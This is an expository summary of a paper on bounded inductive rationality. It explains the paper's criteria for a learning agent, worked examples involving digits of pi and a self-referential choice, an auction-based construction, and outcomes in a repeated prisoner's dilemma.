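*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, avoids the question by counting only the rewards an agent actually receives. For each decision in a sequence, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.

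The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. Its record, the sum of reward minus promise over these tests, must fall without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a known payment x and a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0, and can't predict the digits better than chance. The conditions then apply as follows.

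| Recommendation | Promise | Record in tests | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the payment | x | stays at 0 | estimate must eventually be at least x |
| take the digit | 0.49 | rises | estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 |
| take the digit | 0.60 | falls without limit | agent may reject the promise |

With promises ever closer to 0.50, the agent's estimate must approach at least the larger of x and 0.50. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least that much on average. If x alternates between 0.30 and 0.80, the agent must earn 0.65 on average, so it must almost always take the digit when x is 0.30 and the payment when x is 0.80.

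The theory also handles a choice in which one option's payoff depends on what the agent chooses. The first option pays 0.50. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the first option would want the second, and vice versa. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.50 almost always, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. By contrast, an agent that tried to minimise regret, the difference between its reward and what another option would have paid, would count a loss of 0.50 each time it took the first option, because the second would have paid 1.

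The algorithm for constructing such an agent auctions each decision among the hypotheses. A hypothesis can't bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that never again has enough wealth to bid the reward it promises must have lost an unlimited amount in tests. But the total allowance for all hypotheses over the first million rounds is only about 24. Since no hypothesis can spend more than it has, the agent's average overestimate in those rounds is at most 0.000024.

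If the agent needed no more time than its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record could not get worse.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can always identify an option with a guaranteed reward, the agent's average reward will be at least the average guarantee. The same holds for an option whose rewards look random with a known mean. These guarantees again apply only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can tell us the best way to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem.

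When two such agents play a game against each other, they can converge to play arbitrarily close to any pattern in which each gets more than it could guarantee itself by a fixed choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0. Each can guarantee itself 1/3 by defecting. The agents may still learn to cooperate almost always, for example if they happen to test defection in the same rounds and so find that it yields 1/3. They don't cooperate out of fear of later punishment, because the criterion concerns only the current reward. The agents may also end up defecting almost always.

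Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build such an agent by combining a logical inductor with random or pseudorandom choices. They leave open whether a modified criterion could also make the agent's estimates coherent, as a logical inductor's prices are in the limit.
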